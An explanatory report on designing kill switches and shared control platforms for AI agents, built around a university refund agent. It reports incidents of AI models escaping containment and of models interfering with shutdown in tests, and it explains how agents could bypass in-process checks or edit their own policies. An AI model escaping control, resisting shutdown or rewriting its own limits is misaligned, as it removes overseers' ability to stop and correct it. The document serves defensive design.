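For the refund agent, one press of the kill switch could start three of these interventions in a fixed order. First, the gateway blocks the agent's requests, which takes effect at once. The sign-in service then revokes the agent's tokens, in case it has a route around the gateway. Finally, the platform saves the agent's working state for investigators and ends the process. Ending the process before saving this state could destroy evidence of what the agent was about to do.

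It also matters which program checks the switch. In the post *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) built a simulated agent that makes five paid calls a second and never stops on its own, then tested four ways to stop it: a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a detector for repeated behaviour. The hard stop is a flag stored outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it. In the sample code, though, the agent's own loop reads the flag, so an agent that could edit its code could skip the check. The loop also continues if the flag is missing, so this version fails open. Checking the flag at the tool gateway avoids the first weakness, because the agent's code doesn't run there.

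### Levels of stop

An operator also has to choose how much to stop.

| Level | When the university would use it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| One run | One refund request is stuck in a loop | One student waits |
| Agent | Several runs of the refund agent are making wrong payments | Staff handle refunds by hand |
| Application | The refund request form itself exposes personal data | Students cannot submit requests |
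| Tool | The payment function pays the wrong accounts, whoever calls it | Every application that makes payments loses that function |
| Model | A supplier's new version behaves badly | Every application that uses this version stops or changes model |
| Whole platform | An attacker controls the tool gateway | All 40 applications stop |

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is a commercial example. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

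The gateway can apply a narrow stop only if each request carries the right label. To stop only run refund-7f3a, for example, it needs the run number on every request from that run. Shared service accounts rule out narrow stops. The drafting assistant's use of Dr Okafor's account is worse, because revoking that account's access would also lock her out of her own files.

Early in an incident, the operator may not know which part is at fault. If wrong payments could come from either the refund agent or the payment tool, stopping the tool prevents them in both cases. Staff also lose the tool, but the operator can narrow the stop once the cause is known. Stopping only the agent at first risks more wrong payments while the operator looks for the cause.

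### How much harm happens before a stop

The number of harmful actions before a stop takes hold depends on the agent's speed and on three delays:

harmful actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose a fault in the payment lookup hides earlier refunds, so the refund agent repays the same £200 fee every two seconds, or £6,000 a minute. Assume for now that the agent has no daily limit and that an operator notices the fault and decides to act immediately. The loss then depends only on how the agent's authority ends.

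- If the agent keeps its authority until a 60-minute credential expires, it can pay out up to £360,000.
- With a 5-minute credential, the figure is up to £30,000.
- If the gateway checks the switch on every request, it refuses the next payment, and at most the £200 already on its way is lost.

The first two figures are upper limits, because the credential may already be partway through its life when the operator acts.

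However, nobody notices a fault immediately. If detection takes ten minutes, the agent pays out £60,000 before anyone uses the kill switch. A spending limit can reduce that amount, but a kill switch can't. Suppose the finance office has raised the agent's daily limit from £3,000 to £5,000 for the start of term. The agent reaches the limit after 25 payments, in about 50 seconds.

| How authority ends | Loss with instant detection | Loss with ten minutes of detection | Loss in one day with a £5,000 cap |
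|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credential expires | Up to £360,000 | Up to £420,000 | At most £5,000 |
| 5-minute credential expires | Up to £30,000 | Up to £90,000 | At most £5,000 |
| Check on every request | At most £200 | About £60,000 | At most £5,000 |

Without a cap, replacing the 5-minute credential with a per-request check saves up to £30,000, while cutting detection time from ten minutes to one saves £54,000. A university that already has short-lived credentials may therefore gain more from a better alarm than from a faster kill switch. An alarm for repeated identical payments, similar to Hemingway's loop detector, could go off within seconds.

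The cap works only if the gateway counts the payments itself, since a total taken from the faulty lookup would also be wrong. The cap resets each morning, so an unnoticed fault would cost £5,000 a day. The first refusal at the cap should therefore alert an operator. Hemingway repeats a developer's account of two agents that sent each other messages for eleven days while every health check passed. Someone then noticed the invoice, which was for $47,000, or about $4,300 a day.

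Some harmful behaviour may escape detection. Axios reports on a test in which Anthropic's automated monitoring faced 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. If nobody detects an attack, only a cap limits the harm. Caps can apply to actions as well as spending. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's emails.

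### OpenAI's revised procedure

OpenAI changed its shutdown procedure after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Automated monitors should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI applies this 30-minute limit to the most severe alerts. The company also promises clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

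This procedure sensibly requires a pause when there is doubt. But its two periods add up to an hour, in which the looping refund agent would pay out £360,000. OpenAI may accept the delay because false alarms would interrupt expensive training. Pausing the refund agent disrupts the university very little, so the university can pause it first and investigate afterwards.

Soon after the new arrangements took effect, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it got out on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model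 ran for another two and a half hours. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) gives the same figure. OpenAI then paused training for a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

By Forkast's timings, detection took 15 minutes, half the time that OpenAI allows. The model then stayed online for another 150 minutes, five times as long as staff have to rule out a false alarm. At the refund agent's rate, the university would lose £90,000 before the alarm and £900,000 after it. An automatic shutdown therefore needs a manual backup that works by a different route.

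### Knight Capital and the European trading rule

Financial firms have dealt with this problem for longer, because trading programs also act faster than people can follow. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once activated a now-abandoned function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the market opened, the old function kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

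All three delays in the formula contributed. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse. A switch that halted all orders would have let them stop the losses before they understood the fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders.

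Since January 2018, an EU regulation has required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. Firms' monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

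Much of this rule would suit the refund agent, including the link between stopping and identity. But orders on an exchange have a standard form and can be cancelled in a standard way. An agent's actions may include emails, changed records and payments, each in a different system with its own way of cancelling, if any. The rule also covers only unexecuted orders, so Knight could not have used such a switch to return the shares it had already bought.

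### Sub-agents, queues and half-finished refunds

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that stopping a parent agent does not stop the sub-agents it has created, which may have their own credentials. If an operator halts the refund agent, its attachment reader could keep opening medical letters.

The attachment reader's token includes the parent's name for information only, so the gateway can't base a refusal on it. The university could instead have its authorisation server put the run number in a main field of every token, including those of sub-agents. The gateway would then refuse any request whose token has the number of a halted run. To stop the whole agent, the platform would look up all the agent's current runs and halt each one, and the authorisation server would refuse to start more.

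Queued work needs separate treatment because it may no longer depend on the agent's credentials. Suppose the finance system collects approved refunds and sends them to the bank at 17:00. If an operator halts the agent at 16:30, the wrong payments still go out unless someone removes them from the queue. The finance system should keep the run number with each queued payment and check that number with the gateway again before sending. The delay is useful because staff can cancel a queued payment far more easily than they can recover one from a student's bank account. Scheduled emails and overnight jobs need the same check.

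A stop can also interrupt a transaction halfway. For each refund, the agent sends the money, marks the original payment as refunded and emails the student. If an operator stops the agent just after it sends the money, the record still shows that the student is owed £140, and a clerk who takes over might pay it again.

Two precautions prevent this. The finance system can require a unique reference for each refund and reject a second payment with the same reference, whoever requests it. The platform can also list unfinished runs as soon as someone presses the switch, by finding allowed actions that have no result in the log. A clerk then completes or reverses each run.

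Undoing an agent's effects is a separate task from stopping it, and isn't always possible. The university can correct a payment record, but it can only ask a student to return money, and it can't recall a confidential document that someone has read. The Stanford Law School article describes a framework in which a "Rollback and Quarantine" control follows the kill switch, reversing changes and isolating the agent. Isolation should come first, because any copy of the agent that is still running may change records again after staff restore them.

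### Switches held by suppliers and governments

A model supplier can also stop the university's agents. OpenAI reviews the reasoning and actions of models that customers use through its programming interface, looking for signs of misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, this system can stop a conversation and, for some types of request, block further execution. It can also flag legitimate activity or miss a problem, so OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards. If the refund agent ran on such a model, a false alarm could halt it between making a payment and recording it. The precautions against half-finished work are therefore useful even if the university never uses its own kill switch.

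A proposed US law would require large suppliers to be able to stop their systems. U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to do four things:

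- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated set of measures. These could begin with slowing the system or disabling one of its capabilities, and could include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the bill's provisions on emergency orders.

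The bill excludes incidents within structured testing, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and spread to another company's systems.

The revenue threshold would exclude a university, but a shutdown order to its supplier could stop many of the university's 40 applications at once. The supplier would have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", so they might get little warning. The bill is still a proposal, and on 6 August Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

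### Safe states

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm if people depend on it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article sets no time limit and doesn't specify the level at which the button must work. These requirements would follow the same delayed timetable as the Act's logging duties. The European trading rule similarly requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

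The safe state differs from one application to another. For the refund agent, the request form stays open and new requests go to a clerk's queue, so students wait longer but lose nothing. A page with a telephone number and the published deadlines can replace the admissions chatbot. That is adequate in March but perhaps not on the day of an application deadline, when thousands of people may call. Switching off lecture transcription may leave a deaf student unable to follow the lecture, so the university needs a human captioner on call or a second transcription service for that student.

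A partial stop is sometimes the best choice. If the refund agent is making wrong payments but its lookups are correct, the operator can block the payment tool and let the agent keep answering questions about existing refunds. This would be unwise if an attacker might control the agent, because read access alone can expose personal data.

Each application's accountable owner should choose and record its safe state before launch, along with the longest time the service can remain off. An operator who has to work this out during an incident will take longer to decide, and each minute of delay costs £6,000.

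### Who may press the switch, and how to practise

An operator who isn't sure what is happening should be able to stop an agent easily, but restarting it should be difficult. At the university, anyone on the technical rota or in the student finance office could be allowed to stop the refund agent without asking a manager. Restarting it would need approval from the accountable owner and a second person who has seen the cause of the problem. Stops at higher levels affect more people, so fewer staff should be able to order them. Halting the whole platform might be a decision for the head of security or a deputy, one of whom must always be reachable.

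Automatic monitors can also trigger the kill switch, particularly for narrow stops such as halting a single run, where a mistake delays only one student. A monitor able to halt the whole platform could mistakenly interrupt every service on it. An attacker who gained control of the switch could also shut down the university's services, so operators need strong authentication and the platform should log every use of the switch.

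People also need to know that the institution will not punish them for a reasonable false alarm. Someone who expects to explain every interruption to an annoyed head of department will probably wait for more evidence before stopping the agent. The rota must also match the agent's hours. The refund agent can pay only between 08:00 and 18:00 on working days, so the university needs no night shift for it.

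Many organisations cannot cut off an AI agent in a single step. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports a NewCore survey of 214 leaders, conducted by the survey platform Gather in November 2026, in which two out of three said they could not do so. Most of their companies let agents sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most used three or more sign-in methods at once. An operator would then have to find and withdraw the agent's access in each system separately.

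In the survey, companies that had named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a kill switch that worked in one step. This doesn't establish that naming owners leads to better switches, since well-run companies may do both. NewCore's chief executive uses the result to argue that identity providers should hold both the owner's name and the switch, so the company may have a commercial interest in the finding. The surveyed leaders also described their own arrangements, and some of the switches they counted might fail in use.

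A drill can test this. For the refund agent, it could run as follows.

1. A tester starts a marked run that pays one penny to a university account every two seconds. The run also starts a sub-agent and places one payment in the evening queue.
2. An operator on the rota receives the alert and presses the switch from whatever device is at hand, including a phone.
3. The tester compares the time of the alert, the time of the press and the time of the last payment in the finance system's own records.
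4. The tester checks that the sub-agent has stopped and that the queued payment has not gone out.
5. The accountable owner restarts the agent and confirms that it doesn't repeat any payment.

The third step measures the actual time to decide and time to take effect. If the last payment came four minutes after someone pressed the switch, the gateway was probably not checking it on every request. The university should also repeat the drill after changes to the gateway or the sign-in service, because a change could disconnect the switch and no error would appear until someone tried to use it.

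### Two objections to kill switches

Some security specialists think that institutions place too much faith in kill switches. Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control vendor Teleport, argues in a TechInformed article that anyone who relies on one has already made a fundamental mistake, because the agent should never have had the power to take the harmful action. The article cites an agent that deleted a company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) also favours containment over kill switches.

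The formula supports part of this argument. No operator could have noticed a fault, decided what to do and pressed a switch within nine seconds. For fast, irreversible actions, the agent's scope has to prevent the harm, and an institution that would rely on a kill switch to stop them should narrow the agent's permissions instead.

But a good scope doesn't make the switch unnecessary. The looping refund agent had a sensible policy that limited refunds to what the student had paid, and the policy failed because the lookup behind it was faulty. An agent can also make permitted payments that are wrong for reasons no policy mentions. Rewriting the policy would require someone to find the cause and write a correct rule under pressure. Knight's staff increased their losses by attempting this kind of repair. With a switch, the operator can stop the payments first and find the cause later. Each use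 should still lead to a review of the agent's scope, since a permission may have been too wide.

Kontsevoy also observes that revoking an agent's privileges is nearly impossible when nobody can tell which identity it used. Giving each agent its own identity removes that obstacle.

The Stanford Law School article raises a different objection, criticising a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley for recommending shutdown mechanisms without explaining how they would still work if an agent tried to get around them. An agent might do so even without a wish to survive, simply because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the shutdown mechanism must work without the agent's cooperation.

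This objection rules out any switch that the agent can alter. If the refund agent could edit its own policy, it could restore a permission that an operator had just removed. The same applies to systems such as Progent, in which a model proposes changes to the policy during a task. The platform should store the switch's state separately from any policy that a model can influence, and should keep a halted agent halted whatever the policy permits.

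An agent that cannot write to the switch, the policy or the gateway's settings has far fewer ways to get around a stop. The university can test this by trying to change each of them with the refund agent's credentials, and every attempt should fail. The university should also consider which other credentials the agent could have read, because an agent that has copied an administrator's password can log back in as that administrator. After a serious incident, staff should revoke the agent's own credentials and also replace every other secret it could have read.

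Agents that administer computer systems are the hardest to stop reliably. If the university used one to maintain the cluster that runs its platform, the agent would need permission to restart programs and change settings, possibly including the gateway's. That agent's kill switch has to run on separate machines, under administrator accounts that the agent cannot use or reset.

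## The argument for placing controls in a shared platform

In the examples so far, the refund agent's limit, log and kill switch are in the university's gateway. The refund team could have built them into the agent instead, and the teams behind the other 39 applications could have done the same. The argument for putting these controls in the platform has four premises.

1. A check inside an application fails together with that application.
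2. Separate builds cost more in total and come to differ from one another.
3. A record convinces other people only if the party it concerns did not produce it.
4. A stop sometimes has to reach every application at once.

There is a separate objection to each premise. Other objections apply to any central control: some agents never use it, it may lack context, it can fail or be attacked, and it gives its operators power.

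### Enforcement inside and outside the agent's process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its check in the agent's own process. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other programs normally can't alter. The toolkit attaches to extension points that agent frameworks already offer, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent (Microsoft, 2026). When the model requests a tool, the framework passes the request to the toolkit and runs the tool only if the policy allows it. Microsoft says the audit log also runs "in the same process".

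*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that any code in that process can change the policy, skip the check or call the tool directly. If the refund agent installed a package that an attacker had corrupted, the package could raise the £200 limit and alter the log to match. A hijacked model that can only request tools is less of a threat to the check, because the framework still submits each request for checking. The threat grows once the model can write and run code.

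AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues' proposed design, puts the checks in a security kernel outside the agent's control. The agent reaches models, tools and storage only through three adapters, and the kernel holds the agent's private key. While a tool runs, the operating system also blocks access to any file or network address that is not on a list prepared for that call. This restriction is useful because a check on tool calls covers only the request. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that a tool can then start another program that the check never examines.

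Zou and colleagues do not require AgentKernel to run as a separate process. It can be an embedded library, a gateway or a helper program beside the agent, provided that the agent has no other route to its models, tools and storage. Whoever deploys it has to close any other routes. Zou and colleagues report no tests of its speed or security, and they based the table that rates it above Microsoft's toolkit on their own reading of public documentation.

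Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested one policy at four positions in a control system that Shaw built: a wrapper inside the agent's process, a tool gateway, a proxy on the network path and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In 1,865 comparisons, the other three positions always gave the same decision as the wrapper, but for a few unusual inputs the hook never consulted the decision point. The test measured consistency, not resistance to attack. Even the wrapper got its decisions from a separate service, so the result is little evidence about a library that makes its own decisions.

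A separate check can also fail, but usually for different reasons from the agent. A single fault is therefore less likely to make the agent misbehave and also disable the check that would limit its misbehaviour.

### One build or forty

PayPal sends its applications' calls to AI models through a single gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when each application connects directly to each supplier, long-lived keys spread through the applications, and every team authenticates, logs and protects data in its own way. For access control and audit evidence, Sure makes the same claim, but in a reference model without measurements.

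Building shared controls takes a lot of work at first. Oswal and Cadeddu compared two agents that did the same job and found that the governed one needed several times as much code. Most of that code was reusable, so they estimated that the tenth agent would take a small fraction of the effort of the first. An institution with two simple agents might never save enough effort to make up for the initial work.

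A shared policy doesn't guarantee the same protection everywhere, though. In Shaw's tests, the tool gateway could not carry 1,195 of 1,540 cases. The test set-up accounted for 878 of these, but in the other 317 the gateway had no way to pass on something the case needed, such as a credential's expiry time. If a request arrived without a destination, the system treated any rule about destinations as "not applicable" and let the call through. A rule such as "send student data only to university addresses" might therefore never take effect at one enforcement point. The university should send a forbidden request through each enforcement point and confirm that each one refuses it.

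A mistake in a shared control also spreads further than a local one, since a bad rule can block all 40 applications at once. PayPal reduces this risk by running new controls in "shadow mode" first. The gateway evaluates each new rule on real traffic and records what the rule would have done, but blocks nothing until administrators understand the effect.

### Records and stops

If the finance office and the refund team disagree about a payment, the gateway's log is better evidence than the agent's own log, because the refund team can't edit it. Moving the log to the platform satisfies the third premise for disputes inside the institution. Settling a dispute with an outsider, such as the student whose £140 never arrived, still requires a copy of the hashes held outside the institution.

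A central log can also lose entries. PayPal's gateway first kept usage records in an in-memory queue, which silently dropped records when it filled up, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. Engineers moved the records to the proxy's access log, which the proxy writes even for refused and interrupted requests, though a crash can still lose the last few seconds of records.

The fourth premise matters most when the fault is in something that applications share. If a supplier's new model behaves badly, an operator with 40 separate switches has to find and stop each application that uses it, and some of the switches may not work.

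A stop command from a single switch may also fail to reach every copy of the gateway. Each copy of PayPal's gateway regularly fetches the current policy and keeps the last good version if an update fails to load. That is sensible for ordinary changes, but if the university sent a stop as a policy update, any copy that failed to load it would keep letting the agent through. This is another reason to keep the switch's state separate from the policy. Operators also need confirmation that a stop has taken effect, much as PayPal's administrators can compare the saved policy with the one in force.

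### Agents that never pass through the platform

The library supplier's agent runs on the supplier's machines, so the university can't put a gateway in front of everything the agent does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checking an action before it happens from checking the logs afterwards. If a supplier provides logs but no way to intercept actions, the university can only check afterwards, when it is too late to prevent a wrong action.

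The university still controls which records it gives the supplier, and the agent can read only those. If the agent writes to the university's own systems, the university can route those requests through the tool gateway. The contract can require the supplier to provide usable logs and a way to suspend the agent.

Personal accounts are harder to control because no part of the platform is involved when a lecturer pastes an exam paper into a private chatbot account at home. The document store could restrict downloads, but that would also hinder lecturers who have good reasons to work from home. An approved assistant that is good enough to use is probably the better remedy. A slow platform makes the problem worse. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if a person has to register each agent first, people will either skip registration or run their agents outside the control.

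Agents inside the university can bypass the platform as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gateway can't enforce policy on an agent's reasoning, on what it reads from its own memory, or on code it runs in a sandbox. The university has to restrict these agents' network access and keep other systems' passwords out of their reach.

This objection limits how much the platform covers, but the case for it still holds where agents act on the university's own systems. Finding unregistered agents is a separate task.

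### Context that the gateway lacks

A gateway that checks each request separately can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions, as Tallam and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) both point out.

Moving the check into the agent's process doesn't solve this by itself. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges the same gap in its in-process toolkit, which also judges each action separately. A gateway that keeps a record of the session can judge each action in light of earlier ones.

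A gateway can also do more than allow or refuse a request. Tallam proposes six further responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll it back. For example, a gateway without enough context to judge a refund could hold the payment and ask a clerk.

Some facts exist only in the application, such as a complaint that the student mentions in conversation. The application can report them, but an attacker who controls it could make it report false information. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the data's owner sets the maximum permission and an agent's own policy can only narrow it. Under the same rule, a reported complaint could block a refund, but nothing the application reported could raise the £200 limit.

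Their experiments also show how information can leak even when a boundary works as designed. In four cases, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another trial, the leak came from the number of rows that a filter returned. A search for bursary holders in a seminar might return only a count, but if the seminar has one student, the count still reveals whether that student holds a bursary.

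### Failing open or closed

A central gateway is simpler to operate and audit, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also calls it a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck. When the gateway or its decision point is unavailable, the platform can fail closed and refuse every action, or fail open and let actions through.

Oswal and Cadeddu choose to make the control layer fail closed, because otherwise its guarantees would hold only when nothing was wrong. They accept that an outage in the layer stops every governed agent, so the layer has to be as reliable as the most critical application that depends on it.

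PayPal makes the choice separately for each component.

| What fails | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that makes control decisions | Refuses the request |
| The evaluation of an access rule | Refuses the request |
| A required check for sensitive data | Does not send the request |
| An update to the policy | Keeps the last good version |
| The service that collects performance figures | Lets traffic continue |

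The refund agent should fail closed, meaning it stops when the platform's controls are unavailable. Students would then have to wait for a clerk, but an agent that failed open could pay refunds with no limit, daily cap or working kill switch. The agent should also stop if the audit log is unavailable, but not if only the performance dashboard is broken. The admissions chatbot could fail open if it reads only published pages.

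Sasidharan and colleagues report 99.999% availability for PayPal's gateway, by the company's own measure, which would allow about five minutes of outage a year. A smaller team that achieved 99.9% would have almost nine hours of outage a year, some of which might fall on an application deadline.

Shaw's system failed open by default, even where administrators had set a policy to be enforced. Under this setting, when the faulty hook didn't consult the decision point, the system neither stopped the call nor recorded a decision. Microsoft's toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs during evaluation, but allows everything if nobody has loaded a policy. A dashboard may still show the agent as "governed" in that case. The university can test for both faults by attempting a harmless payment with the decision point switched off, and again with an empty policy.

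### A valuable target and a powerful position

PayPal's gateway obtains credentials for every model supplier, so Sasidharan and colleagues call it a "high-value target". They conclude that it must be protected to the same standard as the most sensitive application it serves. AgentKernel's central registry is a similar weak point, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge an identity for any agent.

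An attacker who controlled the university's tool gateway could impersonate any of the applications to pay refunds, read student records and send email. Without a gateway, the attacker would have to break into several applications to do the same, but each would hold its own passwords, guarded by a small team with other priorities. Centralising is safer only if the university uses some of the effort it saves to protect the gateway. It could also run a separate gateway for the finance system, so that an attacker who broke in through library search couldn't reach it.

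The platform's legitimate operators also gain power. They could read what a lecturer asks an assistant about a dispute with the university, block a department's application or quietly relax a rule. PayPal divides this power by letting administrators in each business unit set limits for their own staff, within bounds that platform administrators can lock. When a change to a spending cap needs approval, nobody may approve their own request. Every policy change goes into a record that administrators can add to but not edit or delete from. At the university, the finance office could own the refund policy while the platform team runs the software. Someone outside the platform team should hold a copy of the university's record of policy changes.

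A vendor that hosts the decision point may be able to see the requests, raise its prices or withdraw the service. Microsoft's toolkit has an advantage because its core is open source, works offline and stores policies, logs and keys in standard formats. A university that buys a hosted control should check that it can export its policies, logs and keys in standard formats, and that staff can process refunds by hand if the vendor disappears.

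### Delay, extra components and effort

Oswal and Cadeddu list four drawbacks of their architecture: every action is delayed, each agent needs an extra component, actions are refused during outages, and the work is concentrated at the start. The list is believable because they sell the system, so admitting drawbacks runs against their commercial interest. But they have run it only in a few private pilots, with no measured outcomes, so a buyer can't tell how large the drawbacks would be.

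The extra component is a sidecar, a small program that runs beside the agent and obtains and renews its credentials. Each governed agent needs another container, shared storage, a registration entry and a change to its deployment. Oswal and Cadeddu found this the largest obstacle to adoption, and they consider it unavoidable because an identity that software can assert for itself is not attested.

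The delay comes from a network trip, a policy evaluation and a write to the log. If the platform also signs every log entry before replying, requests have to queue, because each entry in the chain depends on the one before. The platform can instead store the entry safely, reply at once and sign a moment later, but the action may then take effect before its record is tamper-evident. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat when to sign as a security decision.

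Builders of other systems have published figures for the delay that such controls add. *Securing the Agent* (2026) timed document searches with access checks, *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) ran 10,000 simulated traces, and *Governed MCP* (2026) used a language model to judge tool calls.

| Source | What the figure covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rule check inside the agent's process | Under 0.1 ms |
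| Microsoft | Governed messages between agents in a distributed system | 5–50 ms |
| Sasidharan and colleagues | Model call through a gateway | Median 4 ms, 99th percentile 11 ms |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | Check and log entry for a simulated action | Median 12.4 ms, 95th percentile 21.7 ms |
| *Securing the Agent* | Access checks on a document search | About 19 ms |
| Shaw | Decision through the in-process wrapper | Median 39.5 ms |
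| Shaw | Decision through the tool gateway | Median 91.8 ms |
| *Governed MCP* | Tool call judged by a language model | About 358 ms |

The builders each measured their own system, on different machines and with different work, so the rows can't be used to rank products. Shaw used one laptop, and PayPal's benchmark used a simulated model supplier. But the figures do suggest that the delay depends greatly on the kind of check. A rule takes a fraction of a millisecond, a call to another service adds tens of milliseconds, and a language model adds hundreds.

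If the refund agent makes five tool calls for one request, Shaw's slowest arrangement adds about half a second. *Securing the Agent* puts a single call to a supplier's model at three to seven seconds, so a student would hardly notice the delay. Speed is therefore a weak reason to keep the refund agent's checks in its own process, though it is a better reason for an agent that makes thousands of quick calls with little reasoning between them.

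### The platform's own agents

The university's platform may use agents too, for example to forward logs to the security team. Like Oswal and Cadeddu's internal agents, these should be subject to the same controls as any other application.

Oswal and Cadeddu also separate internal actions from customer actions. Internal actions have their own set of names, so a customer's rule can't permit one by accident. An agent could still request an internal action by name, so the system checks that the credential belongs to an internal agent. In the university's case, the refund agent could not request "change policy", and the log-forwarding agent could not request "pay refund".

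If an agent that repairs the platform is subject to the same controls as other agents, it can't get permission to act during an outage in which the platform fails closed. A human administrator therefore needs an emergency account that works without the platform, with strong authentication and a separate record of every use.

### When a check inside the application is enough

Oswal and Cadeddu's conditions for relying on in-process checks were that the set of actions is small and fixed, no outside parties are involved, and no third party needs convincing. To apply them, the university can ask what an application's credentials would allow if the check were missing. The lecture transcription tool might only be able to read one recording and write one transcript to the course folder, so an in-process check is enough. The refund agent could pay out money, so it needs more than an in-process check.

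For the simple tools, Microsoft's toolkit can run as just a policy check, without its identity system. The team should turn on the mode that refuses any action unless a rule permits it, and check with each release that a forbidden action is refused.

The refund agent can also check the limit itself. If its code rejects a £240 request immediately, the student gets a clear explanation sooner, and the gateway still enforces the limit if that code fails.

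Where a control belongs can change as an application grows. If a transcription tool starts emailing transcripts to students, a fault could send the text of a private recording to the wrong people, so its team should move the check on recipients to the platform's gateway.

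## Matching controls to risk across many applications

The refund agent needs its controls in the platform, while the lecture transcription tool needs only a check in its own code. The university must decide how strict the controls should be for each of its 38 other applications.

One uniform rule would not suit all 40 applications. Requiring staff to approve every action would make library search useless, but a rule loose enough for library search would leave the refund agent almost unprotected. Case-by-case review avoids this problem because a committee designs controls for each application separately, but it is slow, and the committee may treat similar applications differently if it reviews them months apart. At 20 hours per review, 40 applications would take 800 hours, or 20 weeks of one person's full-time work.

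Proportionality means that every application uses the same mechanism, with settings that depend on its risk tier, a group of applications that could do similar amounts of harm. For example, the tool gateway checks every credential the same way, but the refund agent's credential might last five minutes and the chatbot's a day. The committee reviews only the top tier. If classifying an application takes half an hour and five applications need a full review, the total falls to 120 hours.

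Some settings should be the same in every tier. Default deny and the ban on agents editing their own logs add almost no burden once they are in the platform, so the university gains little by relaxing them for harmless tools.

### Controls that applications inherit

The US government already shares safeguards between systems in this way. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls that federal systems must draw on. Many of its controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters. One control requires enough storage for audit records but lets each organisation fill in how long it keeps them. An organisation can use the same control on several systems with a different value for each. If a stricter value isn't enough, it can add an "enhancement", such as regularly copying the records to a separate system.

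NIST distinguishes three ways to implement a control. A central team runs a common control, and many systems rely on it, or "inherit" it. The owner of a single system builds and maintains a system-specific control. A hybrid control has a shared part and a local part, such as an emergency plan template that every system owner adapts. NIST's candidates for common controls include authentication, access control, audit logging and incident response, which cover most of what the university's platform does.

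The refund agent's limit is a hybrid control because the platform team runs the policy decision point and the finance office sets the amount at £200. NIST warns that hybrid controls create risk when it is unclear who manages which part. If someone sets the daily limit at £30,000 by mistake, the platform team may assume that the finance office checked the number, while the finance office may assume that the platform would reject an obviously wrong one.

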